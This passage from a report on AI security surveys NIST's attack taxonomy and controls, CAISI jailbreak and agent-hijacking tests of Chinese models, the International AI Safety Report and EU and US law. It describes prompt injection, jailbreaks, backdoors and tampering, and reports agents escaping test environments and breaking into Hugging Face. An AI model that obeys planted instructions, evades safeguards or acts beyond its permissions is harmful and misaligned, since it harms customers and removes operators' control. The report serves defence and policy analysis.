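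A more durable conclusion is that most defences are empirical. Researchers can show that a defence held against the attacks they tried, but they can't guarantee that it will hold against the next one, and the proofs that NIST cites suggest that for some defences no such guarantee is possible. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try seriously to break it themselves. Nasr and colleagues' results, seven months later, support this advice. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

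Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, could in principle provide the missing guarantees. But it is very expensive, and in fields such as aviation engineers use it mainly where regulations require it. Researchers haven't yet scaled it to today's large models.

A model optimised only for accuracy tends to be easier to attack, while one trained to resist attack may be less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring such properties together, so that a company can at least rule out a defence if another is better on every measure. In most cases, however, none of the remaining options is mathematically best, so someone has to choose among them.

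Testing before release can underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck will achieve, and its results go out of date as new attacks appear. Vassilev and colleagues recommend continuing to test after release. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems set limits on what can be proved within a formal system. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Experiments on adaptive attacks already support monitoring, so the case for it doesn't depend on the proof.

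Nobody can audit a model's weights the way programmers audit source code, and Vassilev and colleagues expect this weakness to matter more as people rely more on model outputs. They cite research suggesting that software engineers who lean too heavily on AI coding assistants may write less secure code. An attacker who poisoned such an assistant could do damage through programmers who no longer check its suggestions.

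These conclusions all support the advice to treat a model as untrusted and limit what it can reach. That is the document's most useful advice for a firm like Larkfield, which can change what its agent is able to do but has little control over the model.

Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much risk is acceptable, because they consider this highly specific to each use. Suppose an agent meets ten planted instructions a month and follows 2% of them, so that an attack succeeds about once every five months. If each success costs Larkfield $60, the expected loss is 10 × 0.02 × $60 = $12 a month. For a bank whose agent can make payments of $20,000, the same success rate means an expected loss of $4,000 a month, so no single limit on the success rate would suit both firms.

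That reasoning is sound, but it leaves the hardest decision, whether a system is safe enough to deploy, to firms that often know the least. Larkfield can learn from NIST what could go wrong and which defences are weak, and still not know whether its own system is safe enough.

The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, in which Vassilev and colleagues describe the research as at an early stage. The next edition focuses on agents. NIST (2026) released the draft in November, with a separate index of attacks on agents.

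### From a list of attacks to a list of controls

A taxonomy identifies risks but doesn't give a firm steps for managing them. NIST's more practical documents build on frameworks that many companies already use.

NIST's Generative AI Profile applies its general AI Risk Management Framework to generative models. One of the 12 risks it covers is "value chain and component integration", meaning outside data, models and software that a firm can't trace or hasn't properly vetted. NIST suggests keeping an inventory of third parties with access to the firm's content, and writing contracts that let the firm evaluate a supplier's processes. These are mostly sensible purchasing practices, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model from a well-documented supplier.

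The Cyber AI Profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's widely used outline of what a security programme should achieve. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes tables that add AI-specific considerations to each of the framework's outcomes and give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. The profile covers three subjects: securing AI systems (including AI supply chains), using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that the profile recommends considerations rather than setting requirements, but that customers, investors and regulators tend to think better of firms that follow such guidance.

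The control overlays are meant to be the most specific. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, contains hundreds of measures for all kinds of computer systems, and an overlay adapts some of them to one kind of system. The overlay project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

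The control on provenance, SR-4, requires an organisation to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for certain systems, components and data, but leaves the organisation to specify which ones. A shop with no AI specialist might list its servers and payment software. An overlay for agents could specify that the list should also include the base model, any adapters, the compressed copy that customers use, the plug-ins and the fine-tuning data.

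| Document | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025 edition | Names and classifies attacks | Final since March 2025 |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026 edition | The same, with a focus on agents | Draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December |
| Generative AI Profile | Managing the risks of generative models | Final since July 2024 |
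| Cyber AI Profile | Fitting AI into a cybersecurity programme | Preliminary draft of 16 December 2025; comments closed on 30 January 2026 |
| Control overlays | Specific controls for each kind of AI system | Concept paper of August 2025 and an outline for predictive AI of January 2026; no full draft listed |

NIST planned to publish a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, according to *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025), but doesn't appear to have done so by early December. The overlays are further behind. Only the one for predictive AI has an outline, and Larkfield is not buying predictive AI. NIST has no finished checklist for a customer-service agent yet, so a firm that wants one has to work it out from the general catalogue.

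### Tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

NIST also tests models through a centre that works with developers under voluntary agreements and assesses both American and "adversary" systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some were of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. NIST's published comparisons are mainly of Chinese models against American ones.

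In September 2025, while it was still CAISI, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Its staff ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives two main security results, both for R1-0528, the most secure of the three. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

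The jailbreak result is the more informative of the two because it gives both rates, 94% and 8%, and that gap is too wide to be a quirk of the test. The other result is only a ratio of 12, which could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer would want to know which.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is more detailed. The model came out in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI tested it for indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking, by hiding attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. The tests combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places. For each combination, CAISI chose from 31 publicly known attacks the one that worked best on a separate set of trial scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

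A test with public attacks is fairly weak, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues give. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and ran it five times on one malicious task with one hiding place for the attack. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. This test was narrow, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than the other open-weight models.

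To test jailbreaks, the team wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all obviously malicious, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model to find the most effective one. Even with that jailbreak, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit for a known flaw, in sessions of up to 300 turns. Those tasks lacked the malicious wording, and a safeguard that responds mainly to wording won't stop a hacker who describes the work as routine. GLM-5.2 also complied with sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, with or without a jailbreak.

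CAISI's results show only how hard it is to misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts. Because the model is open-weight, users can also remove its refusals, which would make it easier to misuse.

CAISI's published tests of other Chinese models reveal less about security. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured ability and cost and put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, but didn't report any jailbreak or hijacking tests. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July did cover safeguards, which didn't stop the model from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But K3 gained full control, meaning the ability to run any code, in none of 41 tasks on flaws in the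 Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20.

### How far to trust the comparisons

When NIST released the DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's mission includes ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap between Chinese and American models, while CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a widening one.

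That criticism concerns ability, not security. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the V4 Pro results, so it couldn't have picked the ones DeepSeek did badly on.

CAISI's test setup is a bigger problem for the security results than the politics. In the GLM-5.2 tests, the American closed models ran as the public gets them, with any extra filters their suppliers had added. GLM-5.2 ran on CAISI's own servers, without whatever filters Z.ai's service applies, so the tests partly compared whole products with a bare model. CAISI acknowledges that testing through the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

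The fair way to test a model depends on how the buyer plans to use it. If Larkfield wants to download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, CAISI tested roughly what the shop would use. However, CAISI used a copy compressed to 8 bits, because Z.ai seems to serve that version itself. CAISI checked that the copy matched the developer's scores on science and mathematics questions, but that check doesn't show whether compression weakened the model's refusals. A shop that compressed the model to 4 bits would need to run its own tests.

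The results also don't support the Commerce Secretary's broad conclusion about foreign AI. GLM-5.2 resisted attacks much better than other Chinese models, which fits UK AISI's view that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into defence. A buyer who judged models by nationality alone would treat DeepSeek R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 as equally risky.

The centre's remit also covers backdoors in adversaries' systems, but its GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on them, so a good result in one of these tests shouldn't reassure anyone about poisoning. The omission isn't surprising, because backdoor detection works poorly on large models.

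### When an agent's action counts as its own

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate capable AI agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" happens when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If a planted review makes Larkfield's agent redirect a parcel, the thief instructed the agent, so this isn't a control incident. An action triggered by a deliberately planted backdoor isn't one either. Both can still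 be ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the AI system is the target rather than the source.

This distinction matters because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. If an agent obeys instructions in a planted review, the operator should restrict what it can do after reading text from strangers. If it exceeds its task without being told to, the developer should examine how it learned to behave that way.

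Investigators have to know what caused an event before they can classify it. Larkfield could probably find the thief's review if it had kept the text the agent read, but a backdoor leaves no such evidence. An agent obeying a backdoor could look exactly like one acting on its own, and the developer might spend months examining the wrong part of its training.

Most of the precautions work whatever the cause. The agencies recommend giving agents the fewest permissions they need, running them on single-use machines, sending network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses, and being able to stop an agent quickly. They tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm containment before letting an agent resume work.

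TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* criticises the practices for neglecting the organisations that agents harm. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 incidents that four leading AI developers disclosed between July and October, and says that about half reached an outside party, such as Hugging Face. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time, so the practices weren't written for them. The article also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in raising such concerns, but the point about accounts is a good one, because the agent that sent the parcel to the thief used a valid login.

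### What the November workshop report adds

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, and it published their findings in November. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that ordinary security monitoring may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. The usual tools monitor networks, computers and logins, so at Larkfield they would show that the customer-service agent called the address-changing tool, which it does every day, but not why it made the call.

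Participants also wanted records of what happens inside the AI system, which the report calls "reasoning-layer telemetry". For Larkfield, these would include the retrieved pages and the sequence of tool calls that followed. The logs would also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so they would need protection too.

Containment is also harder than with ordinary malware. The standard response to an infected computer is to disconnect it, but an agent may have access to the order database, the email system and the parcel carrier at the same time, and disconnecting one machine doesn't necessarily end that access. The participants recommended revoking the agent's credentials and organising containment around its permissions. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the incident, because a model can respond differently to similar inputs.

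Suppliers hold some of the missing evidence. Besides the duty to report incidents mentioned earlier, the participants wanted contracts to spell out each vendor's responsibilities. A small business has little power to demand such terms from a company as large as Anthropic or Google. Standard clauses from NIST might help, because customers could ask for those instead of writing their own.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible division into two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, such as the redirected parcel. Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to, would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, such as an agent breaking Larkfield's refund policy with no attacker involved.

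## What the International AI Safety Report says about these risks

The *International AI Safety Report* is for governments deciding whether and how to respond to AI as a whole, whereas NIST writes mainly for people who build, buy and secure AI systems. The report covers jailbreaks, poisoning and supply-chain attacks alongside biological weapons, deepfakes and the job market, and it gives some of these attacks very little space.

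### Who writes the Report

Governments commissioned the Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 30 people write the report and have full discretion over its text. Outside specialists read the early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior academic advisers, a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies commented on a text that assesses their own safeguards. The writers chose which comments to accept. They also put an asterisk beside every cited paper that an AI company published or that has mostly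 company authors, so readers can see which findings come from the industry.

The Report makes no policy recommendations, and the panel endorses no policy. The Report comes close to a recommendation at least once, when it says that developers of open-weight models should not release them without evaluating the risks, although this is directed at companies rather than governments. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published at the launch, the chair said more directly that AI is advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, and that it is now up to policymakers to respond.

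The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it covers none of the models, attacks or incidents of 2026. The report's leaders issued a shorter Key Update between editions because a yearly report dates quickly, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A second update followed in November 2025, but none appears to have followed the 2026 edition.

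### Safeguards that fail less often

Bengio and colleagues write that developers still can't fully prevent models from doing even well-known and overtly harmful things, such as giving instructions for crimes. They cite a study in which putting a harmful request in the past tense could be enough to get past a model's safety training.

The International AI Safety Report also concludes that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a "relatively high" rate. This claim is about attempts to bypass safeguards in general, but the chart supporting it covers only prompt injection, and both of the chart's sources carry the asterisk that marks industry sources. A model can resist one kind of attack and not another. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, later withstood FAR.AI's jailbreak tests but did poorly against prompt injection.

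Almost all leading models undergo adversarial training. The International AI Safety Report calls this training effective but says modern AI systems remain "persistently vulnerable". It works best against the kinds of attack used in training, so it can help while leaving models vulnerable to others. The report also says that progress against the worst cases has been slow.

The International AI Safety Report sees more promise in defence in depth, which means layering independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infectious disease. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because attackers, unlike a virus, can work out how to get past each layer in turn, as they have done in tests. Layering still makes sense because many attackers won't go to that much trouble.

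The International AI Safety Report's warning about red-teaming is useful to anyone reading a supplier's marketing material. Red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they try and what tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or limited access to the model.

### Models that nobody can recall

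The Report's firmest conclusion on these subjects is that developers can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This follows from how files are copied, so it needs no experimental support.

It is less clear how governments should judge a new release. One approach is to assess marginal risk, meaning how much the release adds to the dangers that existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can build up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the level left by the previous one, the total increase is 1.05^10 − 1, or about 63%.

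A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than an open one, because the thief would have a more capable model, could strip out its safeguards, and would have no legitimate company's reputation or legal position to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025. They also report that some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

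### Thin treatment of poisoning and components

The 2026 edition covers poisoning and supply-chain attacks much more briefly. It introduces them in a box in the section on cyberattacks, which is mainly about how attackers use AI. One sentence in the box briefly defines prompt injection, "database poisoning" and supply-chain compromise. The box doesn't mention malicious software packages or malicious model files.

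The terms can also mislead. The study cited for "database poisoning" concerns the files that a system searches while it is running, such as Larkfield's help pages, although the term sounds like corrupting training data. The box cites the experiment in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor only as a reference for supply-chain compromise. It omits the result, which *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) had reported just over two months earlier, so a policymaker who relied on the box would miss the best-known finding on the subject.

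Most of the box is about tampering, which means secretly interfering with a model's development to change how it later behaves, for example by adding a backdoor or a hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established whether this is feasible. Some of the researchers they cite expect hidden objectives to be hard to detect in more capable models, while others think ordinary security measures will be enough. The main worry is that one person or a small group could gain covert influence over very powerful AI. Elsewhere in the Report, "tampering" also covers users who alter an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, which needs no secrecy and already happens.

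The International AI Safety Report says more about the danger of relying on the same few suppliers. A small number of models, mostly American or Chinese, underlie products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can affect every product built on it. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Larkfield and its parcel carrier could therefore buy from different suppliers and still be vulnerable to the same planted text. The attacks that worked across models in Gray Swan's competition support this. Fixing a widely used model after release can also disrupt the businesses that rely on it.

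### What the writers say they don't know

The International AI Safety Report finds little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. Companies disclose very different amounts about their protections, and there is too little incident reporting to show which protections reduce harm. It calls for more research on how protections hold up for different kinds of organisation, including small and medium-sized firms. Larkfield can learn little about preventing refund fraud from results for the best-documented safeguards, which are filters against weapons and hacking.

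AI companies' safety frameworks don't fill this gap. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but most focus on weapons, advanced hacking and AI that acts autonomously. Outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them.

Suppliers in the chain also share little information with one another. Data providers, cloud companies, model developers and hosting sites can each see different risks, and it is hard to tell which risks are most likely or most serious unless they pool what they know. In the case of the redirected parcel, the model's supplier might have seen the same planted wording in traffic from twenty other shops, the carrier would know the delivery address, and Larkfield would have the review. Any one of them could easily mistake the theft for an isolated event.

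Developers usually keep their training data private, so outsiders can't search it for poison. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have good reasons for this, including protecting trade secrets and making models more secure.

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

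### Later statements from overlapping groups

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, is the closest thing to a successor on these subjects. It drew on a meeting in May and on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a complement to the Report that sets a research agenda. It isn't an independent check on the Report, because Bengio sat on its steering committee, Casper was one of the Report's writers, and Mindermann advised the Report's chair.

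The International AI Safety Report says that models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities are reaching the public with safeguards that people can "consistently" circumvent. It describes filtering the training data as the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model, but says prevention alone is not enough once the weights are public. For that reason, it adds a fourth main area of research, on how society can withstand attacks that succeed.

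Casper and Mindermann also give agents much more attention. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing them, including least privilege (giving an agent only the permissions it needs), a traceable identity, and the ability to interrupt it. The evidence behind the principles is uneven, and research on agent supply chains is among the least settled. Casper and Mindermann argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, better research won't be enough, and companies need stronger reasons to use the protections they already have.

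A separate United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary assessment on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the assessment covers seven areas, from science and the economy to human rights and security. Bengio said at the release that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

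### Where the Report and NIST agree and differ

The closest NIST counterpart to the Report is the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | NIST taxonomy, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the science of emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Classify attacks and defences under common names |
| Main readers | Governments | People who build, buy and secure AI systems |
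| Vocabulary | Glossary defines jailbreaking and tampering, but not prompt injection, data poisoning, backdoor or supply chain | Names and numbers each kind of attack |
| Strength of safeguards | Models remain "persistently vulnerable" | Models "remain highly vulnerable" to direct prompting |
| Guarantees | Developers can't yet give robust, measurable assurances | For some defences, a guarantee may be impossible |
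| Poisoning | Brief; feasibility of tampering not established | A chapter on supply-chain attacks |

The International AI Safety Report and NIST agree that current safeguards help but nobody can guarantee they will hold, and that testing before release can miss what happens afterwards. NIST makes the stronger claim about guarantees because it relies partly on mathematical proofs, while the Report relies mostly on the record of attacks so far.

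An official who learned the word "tampering" from the Report wouldn't know whether a supplier's promise of "tamper resistance" covered sabotage during training, removal of safeguards by users, or both. NIST's numbered categories would work much better in a contract.

NIST also gives firms practical advice, above all to treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can access. The International AI Safety Report describes measures such as sandboxing and human approval but, in keeping with its remit, doesn't tell firms when to adopt them. It says more about why companies might protect their customers too little. A developer that delays a release for more testing can lose business to a less careful rival, and much of the harm from a failure falls on other people.

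Several of the Report's statements have become dated since February. The Report calls the success rate of prompt injection "relatively high", but the rate now depends heavily on the supplier, with a tenfold gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Report lists extra computing as a drawback of content filters, but Anthropic's newer filters need little of it. The Report also puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. UK AISI later measured the lead in hacking at only four to seven months.

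Bengio and colleagues made two other statements relevant to the supply chain. They wrote that there were no reports of AI systems carrying out a complete cyberattack in the real world, which is hard to maintain now that an autonomous agent system has broken into Hugging Face. They also doubted whether tampering is feasible. That doubt has been weaker since October, when Hu and colleagues reported their command-running backdoor, but it remains for frontier models.

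## How the risks become legal duties and compliance costs

Neither NIST nor the *International AI Safety Report* can oblige Larkfield or its suppliers to do anything. Legislatures can, and some have now written these attacks into law. A firm's regulatory premium is the extra cost it bears because of how the law treats a risk. It has four parts:

*R* = *C* + (*p* × *F*) + *L* + *D*

*C* is compliance work, such as testing, documentation and legal advice. Expected penalties are the yearly chance *p* of a fine multiplied by its size *F*. *L* is liability, the amount the firm can expect to pay people who sue it, and *D* is the cost of delay, such as profit lost while a product waits for an assessment. The regulatory premium is an analytical term, not a charge regulators levy. The premium includes only extra costs, so a firm that would have tested its systems anyway has a smaller premium than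 a careless rival under the same law.

### Attacks that European law names

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and the safety parts of some products. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, a system's provider (the firm that develops it or sells it under its own name) must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err.

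This wording fits some attacks better than others. Indirect prompt injection probably counts as an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether the wording covers jailbreaks, because the attacker is the system's user and may not be an unauthorised third party. The Act describes model poisoning as tampering with pre-trained components "used in training", which doesn't obviously include a poisoned model that a firm downloads and runs unmodified. A court could still rely on the article's broader terms, which also cover "model flaws".

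Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires security appropriate to the risks. This is sensible because nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors, but it leaves providers unsure how much security is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in the provision and hope that technical standards and benchmarks will make up for them.

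Those standards are late, which is a large part of why the high-risk rules don't apply yet. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, which now apply from 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage security work, because a firm that replaced a weak model with a more robust one might lose its exemption.

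Larkfield's customer-service agent is not high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it even in 2028. If the shop also used the same model to rank job applicants, candidates could raise their scores with hidden text, as they can with the recruiter's system. Under the Act, a firm that uses an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, so Larkfield would take on the provider's full duties.

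### What suppliers owe their customers

The European Commission's *Article 25* requires providers of high-risk systems and the suppliers of their models, tools or services to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. When a customer turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The July amendments made breaches of these duties punishable by fines.

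For Larkfield's recruitment tool, information on known failure modes could include the supplier's own figures for prompt injection. This would help a small customer with no power to negotiate. The European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most advanced models, may also publish voluntary model terms for contracts, which would save Larkfield from writing its own.

The duties have large gaps, however. The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious supplier can say so in its terms of use. Free, open-source tools and components are also exempt from the written agreement, so the maintainers of LiteLLM, an open-source package, would owe Larkfield no agreement. The exemption is reasonable for volunteers, but it leaves customers to check part of the supply chain themselves.

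The open-source exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The publisher of a free open-weight model may therefore need written agreements with providers who build high-risk systems on it, but the article doesn't explain how that would work for a file that anyone can download. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in the Act.

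### Duties for the largest models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the developer to test the model against adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. The testing covers jailbreaks, and the security duty covers theft or sabotage of the model's weights. Improper refunds at Larkfield fall far short of a systemic risk, which has to affect society or the EU market as a whole.

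Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice. The European Commission reports that most relevant companies have signed it. A developer that doesn't follow the Code or a later European standard must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission's *Article 101* also requires officials to take account of commitments in such codes when they set a fine.

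The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer, demand access to a model, or order the model withdrawn or recalled. A recall order would not affect downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A customer could learn from such a summary which kinds of sources a model was trained on, but not whether any document was poisoned.

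Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in one case, two OpenAI models under test produced more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

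### A ban that depends on the safeguards

The clearest European rule on jailbreaks is in the AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers general image tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without "significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

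The preamble to the July regulation lists examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A jailbreak circulating on a forum is presumably foreseeable. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals looks more like significant technical modification, so the model's publisher may not be responsible for it. A provider must also respond when somebody reports that a safeguard has failed.

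Much depends on how regulators interpret these phrases. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation, whereas fines go to the state. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

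Suppose Larkfield sells a kettle under its own brand with a built-in AI assistant. An attacker plants a web page that makes the assistant override the temperature limit, and the kettle starts a fire. Larkfield could be liable as the manufacturer, and the attacker's role would not reduce Larkfield's liability to the customer. The supplier of a defective model in the kettle could also be liable. If Larkfield controlled the kettle's updates and failed to issue one needed for safety, it could not defend itself by arguing that the flaw appeared only after the sale.

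A manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, unless national law excludes this. The defence might cover a well-hidden backdoor. It would be much weaker for prompt injection, because NIST and Britain's NCSC have described that risk in detail.

The Directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. The customer whose parcel went to a thief would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary consumer law. Most attacks on Larkfield's agent cause purely financial losses, so the Directive matters more to makers of cars, medical devices and household machines than to a shop with a chatbot.

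### American rules

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.law), a developer can pay a penalty just for breaking its own framework, so the voluntary commitments it makes there become legally binding.

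SB 53 covers less of the supply chain than the European rules do. According to the California Assembly, amendments limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights, for example, must be reported only if they lead to death or injury. A developer that found a planted backdoor before it killed or injured anyone would not have to report it under that category. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

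The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a much older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have risks a deception case. In 2026, the FTC opened inquiries into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Answering an inquiry costs money even if no case or fine follows, which adds to the premium.

The European figures in the table below come mainly from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11*. Where the table gives both a percentage and a sum, the limit is whichever amount is higher.

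| Rule | Risk it bears on | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
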